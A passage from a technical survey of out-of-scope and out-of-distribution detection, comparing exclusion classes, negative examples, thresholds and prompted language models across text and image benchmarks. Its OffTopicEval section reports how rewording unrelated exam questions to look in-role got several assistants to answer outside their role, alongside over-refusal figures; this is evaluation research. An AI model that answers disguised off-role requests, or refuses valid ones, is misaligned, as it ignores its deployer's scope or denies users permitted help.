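They reported F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of rejected queries that are out of scope). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. F1 also depends on how many test queries are out of scope. When a quarter of CLINC150's intents are known, 80% of the test queries are out of scope. A system that rejects every query then has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 88.9%, although it is useless as an assistant.

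The table gives F1 for out-of-scope queries on CLINC150. The method without negatives trains an ordinary softmax classifier and adds an outlier detector. The last column follows from the make-up of the test set.

| Intents known | No negatives | Open-domain outliers only | Mixtures only | Both | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83.0% | 36.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 84.2% | 28.8% | 85.0% | 90.3% | 75% |
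| 75% | 83.1% | 48.3% | 80.4% | 86.3% | 58% |

Training with both kinds of negative worked best, but with 25% of the intents known, its F1 on out-of-scope requests was only a few points higher than rejecting every request would score. Its average F1 on known intents is better evidence at that setting, at 80.4% compared with 67.3% for the method without negatives. With 75% of the intents known, the two methods were almost equal on known intents, at 89.5% and 89.6%.

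Open-domain outliers helped little by themselves, because a film review is so unlike a request to an assistant that the classifier learns almost nothing from it about which requests to refuse. The source of these outliers hardly mattered when training also included the mixtures. Replacing the reviews and questions with banking queries or programming questions changed overall accuracy on CLINC150 by at most about one percentage point.

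Mixtures can be too similar to in-scope requests. With θ = 0.9, the example above gives (0.82, 0.18), which is very close to a real transfer request but is labeled out-of-scope. A mixture of two intents can also resemble a third. Zhan and colleagues saw accuracy drop significantly on Banking77, a dataset of banking queries, when they used 5,000 mixtures per batch instead of 400. They suspected that some mixtures fell inside known classes.

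Banking77 was also harder in general, because its hidden intents are banking questions too. With 75% of its intents known, F1 for out-of-scope queries was 60.7%, compared with 56.9% for the best competing method.

### DETER and DROID bring back the threshold

*Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DETER, which keeps both kinds of negative but changes the rest of the system. DETER takes vectors from two fixed encoders instead of fine-tuning BERT. One is a general-purpose sentence encoder, and the other was trained to reconstruct corrupted sentences from CLINC150. Only the small network that combines the two vectors is trained to classify, so training adjusts about 1.5 million parameters instead of 125 million.

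DETER also rejects any query whose highest probability is below 0.7. Suppose the classifier gives 0.55 to "transfer money", 0.30 to the exclusion class and 0.15 to all other intents together. Zhan and colleagues' rule would accept the query as a transfer, but DETER would reject it. The exclusion class catches queries that resemble the training negatives, and the threshold adds a check for queries that fit no class well.

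| Dataset and intents known | Method of Zhan and colleagues: known / out-of-scope F1 | DETER: known / out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 25% | 74.0% / 90.3% | 92.2% / 98.4% |
| CLINC150, 75% | 86.7% / 79.6% | 92.2% / 92.5% |
| Banking77, 25% | 67.7% / 82.7% | 87.5% / 97.9% |
| Banking77, 75% | 85.1% / 59.9% | 87.9% / 93.3% |

These gains may partly come from test categories leaking into training. Zawbaa and colleagues write in one place that they reserved the unselected intents for testing, but in another that these intents served as out-of-scope examples during training and validation. Their dataset table lists 11,200 such training queries for CLINC150 at 25%. If the classifier trained on them, most of its out-of-scope test queries came from categories it had seen as negatives. Zhan and colleagues kept those categories out of training. DETER's results also vary without explanation.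 In a separate test of class weights on CLINC150 at 25%, F1 for known intents was about 82%, ten points below the main result.

Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) extended DETER in *DROID*, adding experiments but keeping the two encoders, the negatives and the threshold of 0.7. They varied the number of negatives from 10 to 1,000 of each kind and found that the benefits levelled off after a few hundred. On CLINC150, out-of-scope F1 was typically 95–98% even with few negatives. Such high scores would be surprising if the classifier learned only from a handful of mixtures and unrelated questions, but not if it also trained on thousands of queries from the hidden intents. The dataset table in *DROID* again lists those queries under training.

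Rashwan and colleagues say they tuned the threshold only on known intents, but they also describe validation data that includes 221 open-domain negatives. They chose the threshold with the highest validation accuracy. Raising the threshold can't improve accuracy on known queries alone, because it can only turn correct answers into rejections, so the negatives must have influenced the choice.

### Putting the out-of-scope label in a prompt

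A large language model can classify a request without training on the task if the developer lists the intents in its prompt. The developer can also describe an out-of-scope label there without giving negative examples.

Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, tested out-of-scope detection on conversations between three or more participants. Their prompt named the supported intents, gave the three preceding utterances and told the model to answer "UNK" if none of the intents applied. One dataset had 30 intents and came from television shows, and the other had eight and came from conversations with a hospital receptionist robot.

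Castillo-López and colleagues compared three language models with BERT classifiers trained on ten examples per intent. The BERT classifiers had no out-of-scope class, so they trained five copies and rejected an utterance when the copies' probabilities differed too much.

| Model | Television: accuracy on known intents | Television: out-of-scope F1 | Hospital: accuracy on known intents | Hospital: out-of-scope F1 |
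|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, five copies | 10.5% | 49.4% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 31.9% | 38.7% | 65.4% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 36.7% | 11.6% | 87.2% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 41.2% | 35.1% | 89.5% | 35.9% |

The language models were better at naming intents but worse at using the out-of-scope label. Llama-3 had the lowest out-of-scope F1 on both datasets. BERT's higher F1 on the television data is not impressive, since it classified only about a tenth of the valid utterances correctly. About 38% of that dataset is out of scope, so a system that rejected everything would reach an F1 of about 55%, higher than any of the four systems.

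Castillo-López and colleagues then sent only BERT's uncertain cases to a language model and shortened the list of intents to those BERT rated most probable. On the hospital data, shortening the list raised DeepSeek-R1's out-of-scope F1 from 33.3% to 45.0% and Mixtral's from 13.3% to 40.5%. A longer list may make a language model more likely to match an out-of-scope request to an intent that seems to fit. The hospital test had only 160 utterances, so a few different answers could change these figures considerably. On the television data, DeepSeek-R1 gained just one point.

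### Teaching a model to use the label

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) also passed uncertain requests to a language model, but they first trained it to use the out-of-scope option (*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*). A small classifier proposes the three most probable intents for a request. The language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reads a description of each and either picks one or labels the request out of scope.

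The negatives for this training come entirely from known requests. One example pairs a request to transfer money with the classifier's proposed intents, and the right answer is "transfer". Another pairs the same request with three randomly chosen wrong intents, such as telling a joke or changing the language, and the right answer is "out of scope". Because the request is the same in both, the model has to compare it with the intent descriptions and cannot succeed by learning what out-of-scope requests look like.

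Zaera and colleagues tested the system on 6,492 real requests to a company's assistant. When every request went to the language model, training raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8%, with precision almost unchanged at about 51%. Accuracy on valid requests rose from 76.8% to 85.6%. On three public datasets, however, training lowered accuracy on valid requests by 0.2 to 6.3 percentage points.

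The random negatives may be too easy, because the wrong intents in training usually have nothing to do with the request. In use, an out-of-scope request is paired with the three intents the classifier found most similar to it.

### A described label and a learned class

A label in a prompt and a learned exclusion class can both produce the answer "out of scope", but a learned class, such as CLINC150's 151st, is defined by its training queries. To move its boundary, a developer has to change the negatives or their weight and train again. If the assistant gains an intent that used to count as out of scope, the old negatives for that intent become mislabeled.

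When a label is given in a prompt, the developer can add an intent by editing the list. The model relies on what it already learned about language, so it can in principle reject a topic for which nobody collected negatives. But the prompt doesn't show how close a request must be to an intent to count as a match, and the intent's name may be too vague to determine this. Llama-3's very low scores suggest that a model may choose the nearest listed intent even when the prompt allows it to choose none.

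Training on wrong lists of intents lies between the two. The model learns from examples, but it learns to compare a request with whatever descriptions are in the prompt. Zaera and colleagues found evidence for this. A model they trained on one company's intent descriptions did about as well on two other companies' datasets as models trained on those companies' own descriptions. A classifier with an ordinary 151st class could not transfer this way, because its outputs are tied to a fixed set of intents.

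### Off-topic questions in disguise

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models stay within a described role when they answer users directly. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each set listed what the assistant should and should not do, gave a standard refusal and included examples of both kinds of response.

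Each assistant received 50 questions within its role and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. It also received versions of the exam questions that another language model had reworded to look like requests within the assistant's role. The table shows results in English.

| Model | Valid questions accepted | Exam questions refused | Disguised exam questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
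| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Most of these models reliably refused plain exam questions, but disguising the questions easily fooled several of them. Mistral refused more disguised questions than Llama or Qwen, though it also refused more than a quarter of valid ones. Unlike most of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly all the plain questions. Developers have since released newer models than those in this table.

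The figures for disguised questions show how much the wording of a request can affect how a model handles it. They do not measure how well a model would refuse requests on nearby topics, such as a mortgage question when its role covers only account balances, because a physics problem presented as a bank customer's query is still about physics.

Lei and colleagues tried one remedy that needed no training. After each user's question, they added a sentence telling the model to forget the preceding text and focus on its instructions. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of valid ones. With the same sentence, Gemma-3, another open model, accepted only 37.1% of valid questions, down from 73.7%. Developers therefore have to remeasure both wrongly accepted and wrongly refused questions after changing even one sentence of a prompt.

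### Scoring text when few negatives are available

A summarisation or translation model has no list of intents, so it needs a separate score to detect unfamiliar text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that developers can train with many negatives, a few or none. For example, negatives may be scarce when the model translates from a language with few speakers.

Language models represent a text as a series of vectors, one for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A common method for detecting out-of-scope requests averages these vectors and measures how far the average lies from that of the training texts. Averaging can hide what is unusual about a text. For example, if in-scope texts have tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and out-of-scope texts have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both kinds average to (0, 0).

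AP-OOD learns a set of directions in the vector space. For each direction, it averages a text's token vectors, giving more weight to those that point that way. It then compares this average with the corresponding average for the training texts and adds up the squared differences along the learned directions. The total, d², is large for a text unlike the training texts.

Without negatives, training makes d² small for valid texts. Shrinking the learned directions to zero would do this trivially, so the loss includes a term that penalises short directions. Hofmann and colleagues tested this version on a model that summarises BBC news. With a threshold that accepted 95% of valid texts, the method accepted 4.7% of outside texts on average, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. Articles from CNN and the Daily Mail were the hardest to detect, with 12.9% accepted.

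When negatives are available, the loss changes to:

- for a valid text, d²
- for a negative example, −λ × log(1 − exp(−d²)).

The quantity exp(−d²) acts as the probability that a text is valid. With λ = 1, a negative with d² = 0.1 has a 90% probability of being valid and adds 2.35 to the loss. At d² = 3, the probability is 5% and the negative adds only 0.05. Training therefore pushes negatives away strongly when they look valid and has little effect on them once they are far away.

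The loss is this total divided by the combined number of valid and negative texts. With 10,000 valid texts and 100 negatives, the negatives supply about 1% of the terms, and their influence grows as the developer collects more of them or raises λ. The negatives also remove the need for a separate penalty on short directions, because if the directions shrank to zero, d² would be zero for every text and the loss for even one negative would become infinite.

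## 2018–2026: the case for an explicit exclusion class, tested

By the end of 2018, several researchers had criticized the exclusion class. Lee and colleagues saw it overfit to house numbers, Dhamija and colleagues objected that it confines all outside inputs to one region, and Hendrycks and colleagues found it less competitive than ordinary softmax outputs. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, added three practical objections to a "none" class.

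### Defining, sampling and modelling "none"

Developers first have to define "none". For a speech system, it could mean all other languages or all conceivable sounds. They then have to represent its variety with a finite set of training examples. The network also needs much more capacity to model that variety, which Shafaei and colleagues considered the most serious problem. They thought an exclusion class might work reasonably well for small inputs, such as those of a text-recognition system, but expected it to become harder as inputs get larger.

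The problems of definition and sampling affect any method that trains on negatives. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, encountered them when using the losses of Dhamija and colleagues, which have no exclusion class. They used photographs of scenes as negatives for an ImageNet classifier and ImageNet photographs as negatives for a scene classifier, after removing classes that appeared in both. They concluded that such negatives can help, but that finding suitable ones is impractical for large image datasets. When a classifier has a thousand or more classes, it is hard to find images that clearly belong to none of them.

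The capacity objection applies more directly to the exclusion class. Dhamija and colleagues had expected a network with a uniform target to use less of its capacity to learn what the negatives look like.

### A test with three datasets

Shafaei and colleagues tested the sampling problem by training on one outside collection and testing on another. If the valid images came from CIFAR-10, for example, they would train a network to separate them from one other collection, such as handwritten digits. They would then test it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and an equal number of images from a third collection, so guessing would be right half the time.

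Across 308 combinations of datasets, these yes/no networks almost perfectly separated the two datasets they had trained on, but their average accuracy dropped to 68% on the third. Earlier work, which trained and tested detectors on the same pair of datasets, had therefore made them look much better than they were.

Each network had seen only one outside collection, and the drop shows how easily a network can overfit to such a narrow set of negatives, as Lee and colleagues had found with house numbers. Shafaei and colleagues argued that a larger set would not solve the problem, because new kinds of input can always appear. They did not test a large and varied set, which could still cover enough of those kinds to be useful.

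### 100,000 negatives in one class

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) did try a varied set of negatives in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*. They took 100,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that Hendrycks and colleagues had used, and assigned them all to a single exclusion class, K+1. They trained a CIFAR classifier on the known classes and the negatives together, using the ordinary classification loss. They used the predicted probability of the exclusion class as the out-of-distribution (OOD) score.

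The table gives the share of valid images that raise a false alarm when the system catches 95% of outside images. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Known classes | Outside images | Outlier Exposure | Exclusion class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 4.8% | 2.0% ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 12.1% | 0.1% ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 (scenes) | 17.3% | 0.2% ± 0.1 |
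| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.7% | 0.1% ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 42.9% | 40.5% ± 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 57.5% | 9.3% ± 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 (scenes) | 49.8% | 23.4% ± 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 12.1% | 13.3% ± 14.7 |

The exclusion class did far better on scenes, with both sets of known classes. On CIFAR-100, its results for house numbers and noise averaged about the same as Outlier Exposure's, but they varied so much between runs that a developer who trained only once could get a much better or much worse detector. Thulasidasan and colleagues counted a rival method as equal to theirs if its result was within one standard deviation, so a large spread made their method more likely to count as at least equal.

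Thulasidasan and colleagues took the Outlier Exposure figures from Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. Both used the same network, but Hendrycks and colleagues usually added outliers only in a short final phase of training, whereas Thulasidasan and colleagues put the negatives in the training set itself. The methods therefore differ in both output and training schedule, and some of the improvement may come from the longer exposure to negatives.

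They say the method is simpler than Outlier Exposure because it has no weight λ to tune. But the number of negatives has much the same effect as λ. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this classifier was trained on two negatives for every valid image, and its exclusion class was 20 times as large as any known class. Bisgin and colleagues' class weights gave each negative very little influence, and their exclusion class performed much worse. This contrast is consistent with Palechor and colleagues' suspicion that such weights make an exclusion class less effective.

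None of the outside collections in the table closely resembles CIFAR, and some of the scenes may be known unknowns, as in the tests of Outlier Exposure.

### Mixed results on text

For text, Thulasidasan and colleagues used Wikipedia passages as negatives. They used the same three sets of known classes as Hendrycks and colleagues: discussion topics (20 Newsgroups), question types (TREC) and film reviews (SST). Each cell gives the false-alarm rate with Outlier Exposure, then with an exclusion class.

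| Outside text | 20 Newsgroups | TREC | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (short statements) | 12.5% → 3.9% | 4.2% → 12.0% | 33.4% → 20.9% |
| Multi30K (image descriptions) | 3.2% → 0.8% | 0.3% → 8.3% | 33.0% → 70.9% |
| WMT16 (sentences for translation) | 2.0% → 1.4% | 0.2% → 4.7% | 17.1% → 31.6% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 18.6% → 1.8% | 0.6% → 0.0% | 32.6% → 0.7% |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 3.9% → 0.8% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 11.3% → 0.1% |

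The exclusion class did better in every comparison on 20 Newsgroups but worse in five of the other ten. Those five all involve short texts, while it did better in every comparison on both kinds of review. Reviews, like encyclopaedia passages, tend to be longer, so the classifiers may have learned to associate text length with the exclusion class.

The result for IMDB and SST shows how hard it is to define "none". Both contain film reviews, but the exclusion class separated them almost perfectly, probably by using differences between the two sources.

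The comparison may also mix two thresholds. Thulasidasan and colleagues label all these figures as FPR95, but Hendrycks and colleagues reported their text results at an easier threshold, one that catches 90% of outside texts rather than 95%. If Thulasidasan and colleagues used the published figures unchanged, their comparison understates how well the exclusion class did relative to Outlier Exposure.

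### Several classes with self-assigned labels

Another way to handle the variety of outside inputs is to give the classifier several exclusion classes. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) have the network assign negatives to these classes, so the developer does not have to.

They first trained a classifier on the known classes. They then added five exclusion classes for CIFAR-10, or ten for CIFAR-100, and trained further with Tiny Images as negatives. Each time a negative came up, the network's own prediction set its target:

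- If the highest output was an exclusion class, that class became the target.
- If the highest output was a known class, the target was an exclusion class picked at random.

A classifier with two exclusion classes, A and B, might give an image of a kettle 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The cat output is highest, so the rule picks A or B at random as the target. If the image later gets 0.2 for cat, 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, its target is B, and further training strengthens that choice. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares this to k-means, which groups unlabelled data by repeatedly assigning each item to the nearest group. In use, the OOD score is the sum of all the exclusion outputs, so it does not matter which exclusion class an input falls into. The kettle's score after the second pass is 0.7.

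The table gives false-alarm rates at the same 95% threshold, averaged over ten runs.

| Known classes | Outside images | Outlier Exposure | Five or ten exclusion classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 19.1% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 15.2% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 26.6% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 52.6% | 18.2% |
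| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 56.0% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 57.8% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 63.6% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.0% | 57.8% |

The exclusion classes did much better on far inputs. They made little difference on near inputs, where the outside images came from the other CIFAR dataset. AUROC improved by 0.9 and 0.2 percentage points in the two near tests, but the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher.

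Training also differed here. Mohseni and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks with negatives for 100 epochs, using five negatives per valid image and a weight of 5 on the negative loss. The standard Outlier Exposure recipe uses 10 epochs and a weight of 0.5, so the exclusion classes may owe part of their advantage to heavier training on negatives.

The number of exclusion classes made little difference on CIFAR-10. Mohseni and colleagues tried 14 values from 1 to 50, and AUROC averaged 91.1% with a standard deviation of 0.31 points, so a single exclusion class cannot have scored more than about a point below the average. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation over eight values was 5.4 points, so the number may matter more there, although Mohseni and colleagues call its effect mild.

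### Rare skin conditions

Medical data often come with labels for the outliers too. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used ordinary digital photographs of skin conditions. The known classes were the 26 most common conditions, each with at least 100 cases. Another 199 conditions were too rare for a classifier to learn individually, and some had only a single case. In an earlier study of such data, the 26 common conditions made up about 80% of cases, so a classifier limited to them would have no correct answer for roughly one patient in five.

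"None" is easier to define and sample here than in everyday photographs because dermatologists have already named the rare conditions. Roy and colleagues divided these conditions so that 68 appeared only in training, 66 only in validation and 65 only in the test. The classifier therefore had to detect conditions it had never seen, all of them skin conditions like the known classes. In a clinic, some rare cases would belong to conditions from the training set, so the test may underestimate how well the method would work there.

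Roy and colleagues gave each of the 68 training conditions its own exclusion class. They reasoned that a single class would have to cover conditions that look nothing like one another, whereas separate classes would let the network learn simpler boundaries and richer features. At test time, the OOD score is the sum of the 68 classes' probabilities.

Training on 68 separate classes has a drawback. When the network sees a case of one rare condition, the usual loss lowers the outputs for the other 67 along with those for the common conditions. A new rare condition has no class of its own, so the system can detect it only if those 68 outputs together receive enough probability. Roy and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss. For a rare case, the total is

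−log p(c) − λ × log P,

where p(c) is the probability of the correct rare condition and P is the total probability of all 68. For a common condition, P is the total for the 26 known classes instead.

Suppose the network gives a rare case a probability of 0.1 for its own condition, 0.5 for the other rare conditions combined and 0.4 for the common ones. The first term is 2.30, because the correct condition gets only 0.1. The second is 0.51 before weighting, because the rare conditions together get 0.6. The second term pushes up all the rare outputs, which partly cancels the first term's downward push on the other 67. With λ = 0.1, it cancels about 7% of that push when the total rare probability P is 0.6, and 90% when P is 0.1. The second term therefore matters most for rare cases that the network mistakes for common ones.

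All the methods in the next table used the same network and starting weights, and the figures are averages of five runs. Accuracy counts only the common conditions and ignores the exclusion outputs.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, no outliers | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One exclusion class | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
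| 68 exclusion classes | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 classes and second term, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| 68 classes and second term, λ = 1 | 71.3% | 80.7% | 50.5% |

This comparison is fairer than those on CIFAR, because Roy and colleagues trained every method themselves on the same data. A single exclusion class beat Outlier Exposure, which was hardly better than using no outliers. Rare and common skin conditions share many features, and the exclusion class may have done better because it lets the network keep using those features for the common conditions, though the result doesn't prove this.

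Splitting the outliers raised AUROC by another 2.7 points, and the second term added 1.1. A large λ made the network poor at identifying the common conditions, because it learned mainly to tell common conditions from rare ones.

The 68 outlier labels give the network information that a single label does not. Accuracy on the common conditions also rose, which suggests that the network's features improved in general. The gain from splitting the outlier class therefore does not show that one region is too small for all the outliers. Mohseni and colleagues' method added classes without extra labels, and on CIFAR-10 the number of added classes hardly mattered.

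Training on more outliers also raised AUROC, from 73.1% with 17 conditions (230 cases) to 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68 (1,111 cases). Because the number of cases grew with the number of conditions, the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

The best system, in which Roy and colleagues combined five networks with different starting weights, reached an AUROC of 83.0% but remained unreliable, with an FPR95 of 61.4%.

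### Apple leaves and ImageNet-O

Shah's apple-leaf study from May 2026 has by far the strongest result for an exclusion class. The classifier trained on 8,527 photographs of leaves in five classes, and the methods that needed negatives all used the same 1,600 ImageNet-O images. The table gives AUROC for the three outside collections.

| Method | Negatives | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
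| Softmax | None | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score, no further training | None | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Independent yes/no outputs | None | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| WOODS | ImageNet-O mixed with unlabelled leaves | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |
| Outlier Exposure | ImageNet-O | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | ImageNet-O | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Exclusion class | ImageNet-O | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

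WOODS is a method for developers who have only a set of unlabelled images, some valid and some not. It trains the detector to reject as much of the set as possible while limiting how many known valid images it rejects. Shah found it hard to keep stable, and in early runs it lowered validation accuracy by 20%.

Shah omits the exclusion class from the ranking and calls it an approximate upper bound, arguing that it assumes labelled outside data. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same images in training and also required knowing that they were not leaves. The exclusion class used no extra information about the negatives, so its need for labelled data is not a good reason to omit it.

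Differences in training make the comparison uneven. Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning adjusted the finished softmax classifier at a low learning rate. The exclusion class started from a network trained on ImageNet, because Shah found that adding a class to a finished classifier disrupted its features. The ImageNet network had been trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object and had not yet specialised in leaves, so it may have kept features that help with cars and flowers.

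The loss also differed. The exclusion class was a sixth independent yes/no output, while Outlier Exposure used softmax. Without negatives, the classifier with independent outputs already had an AUROC of 0.794 on flowers, compared with 0.415 for softmax. Adding the exclusion class raised the first figure to 0.999, and Outlier Exposure raised the second to 0.826. Outlier Exposure gained more, though the exclusion class had almost no room left to improve.

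Shah also tried training with Outlier Exposure from the beginning, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but training did not converge stably on a dataset of about 10,000 images. The model with an exclusion class trained successfully from ImageNet weights, which is a practical advantage on small datasets.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* gives the softmax AUROC on flowers as 0.415 in its results table but 0.58 in its text. Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of 0.415 into 0.585, so one figure probably comes from a reversed score. If the text is right, softmax was slightly better than guessing on flowers, and the other methods improved on it by less than the table suggests. In either case, the ordinary classifier's features contained useful information that its softmax output did not show. When Shah scored images by the distance between their features and those of the nearest training leaves,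 AUROC on flowers was 0.81 without any negatives.

The near-perfect scores probably also reflect an easy task. All the valid images are photographs of apple leaves, so the sixth output only has to tell them apart from very different pictures. Shah dropped the less common classes and the leaves with several diseases to keep the task simple. Those leaves, or leaves from other fruit trees, would have tested the exclusion class on inputs that a grower might submit. The study also covers only one dataset and one network, and its single author ran small parameter searches on one computer.

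### Independent outputs without negatives

Shah suggests independent yes/no outputs as a stronger default than softmax for developers who have no negative examples. But Shafaei and colleagues had earlier trained two kinds of network both ways and found that, on average, independent outputs consistently made outside inputs harder to detect than softmax did.

Their average covers many combinations of datasets, including digits, clothing and everyday objects, so it is better evidence for a general rule than the apple-leaf result. The size of the improvement on leaves is also in doubt, because if the softmax AUROC for flowers was 0.58, independent outputs raised it by 0.21 instead of 0.38. A developer with a narrow set of classes could still try both, since neither requires outside data.

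### The cost to the known classes

An exclusion class adds very few parameters by itself. The last layer of Roy and colleagues' network receives 512 features, so each extra output needs 512 weights and a bias, and all 68 extra outputs add fewer than 35,000 parameters. The capacity objection concerns the rest of the network, which has to learn features for the negatives as well as the known classes. If the network lacked the capacity for both, accuracy on the known classes should fall.

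Accuracy on the known classes did not fall in the two studies that trained on domain-specific photographs. Adding one exclusion class raised the accuracy of Roy and colleagues' classifier on common skin conditions from 69.1% to 72.8%. Shah's classifier averaged 94.4% accuracy over the five leaf classes with an exclusion class and 94.2% with independent outputs alone. The second term in the skin classifier's loss was less reliable. With three other sets of starting weights, combining that term with 68 exclusion classes improved detection but lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points compared with a single exclusion class.

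Bisgin and colleagues saw a noticeable drop on ImageNet when the negatives were extremely similar to the known classes, such as other breeds of hunting dog. They suggest looking for class weights between their own and equal weighting to keep accuracy high while improving the rejection of unknown inputs.

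## 2019–2023: what the two approaches compute, and what happens far from the training data

Experiments comparing exclusion classes with uniform targets gave mixed results, partly because the two designs were rarely trained the same way. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out mathematically which outputs minimise each training loss, assuming unlimited data and a network flexible enough to produce any output.

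### The ideal outputs

The ideal outputs of both designs depend on the in-distribution probability, a, and the class probabilities, c(1) to c(K). Here a is the probability that an input comes from the valid data rather than the negatives, and c(1) to c(K) are the probabilities of each class if the input is valid.

Suppose there are three known classes, and input A has a 0.9 probability of being in-distribution. If it is in-distribution, its class probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the training data contained 1,000 copies of A, 900 would be in-distribution, with 360 labelled class 1, 315 class 2 and 225 class 3. The other 100 would be negatives.

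With an exclusion class, those 100 copies carry the label K+1. The usual loss is lowest when the outputs match the label frequencies, so the ideal outputs are 0.36, 0.315 and 0.225 for the known classes and 0.10 for the exclusion class. In general:

- known class i: a × c(i)
- exclusion class: 1 − a.

With a uniform target, each negative counts as one third of an example of every class. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe this as listing every negative K times, once under each label. The 100 negatives add 33.3 to each class's count, so class 1 has 393.3 out of 1,000 and an ideal output of 0.39. In general, the ideal output for class i is

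t(i) = a × c(i) + (1 − a)/K.

Averaged over all copies of the input, the gradient on logit i is p(i) − t(i), which is zero for every class only when each output p(i) equals t(i). A negative with weight λ counts as λ examples.

Now compare A with input B, which has an in-distribution probability of only 0.45 but class probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution probability | 0.90 | 0.45 |
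| Exclusion class: known outputs | 0.360, 0.315, 0.225 | 0.428, 0.014, 0.009 |
| Exclusion class: exclusion output | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Uniform target: outputs | 0.39, 0.35, 0.26 | 0.61, 0.20, 0.19 |

A is safer by in-distribution probability (0.90 against 0.45), but B is safer by maximum softmax probability under a uniform target (0.61 against 0.39). A is probably valid but hard to classify, while B is more likely than not an outsider but would clearly belong to class 1 if it were valid. Two perfectly trained systems can therefore differ in which input they reject.

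A developer with an exclusion class can choose between these rankings. One minus the exclusion output is the in-distribution probability. The highest known-class output (0.36 for A and 0.43 for B) combines both quantities and ranks B higher. Adding 1/K of the exclusion output to each known-class output reproduces the uniform-target result exactly.

Energy fine-tuning, which gives valid inputs low energy and outliers high energy, ranks inputs by their in-distribution probability, a. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal energy is m_out − a × (m_out − m_in). With margins of −23 for valid inputs (m_in) and −5 for outliers (m_out), input A has an energy of −21.2 and input B has −13.1, so A is again safer.

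If the out-of-distribution inputs a system encounters are distributed like its training negatives, no score can detect them better than the in-distribution probability. Otherwise, that probability may be misleading, and the class probabilities can help because they do not depend on the choice of negatives.

### When a uniform target loses information

Mixing the two quantities can also make them impossible to separate. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same in every country. The training photographs show both sides, and the negatives are poker chips.

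The classifier's best output for the common side is equal probability for every country. A uniform target for a poker chip is that same output, so the classifier's output can't distinguish the two. An exclusion class makes the outputs different. With 20 countries, the classifier would give the common side a probability of about 0.05 for each country and almost zero for the exclusion class, but for the chip it would put nearly all the probability on the exclusion class.

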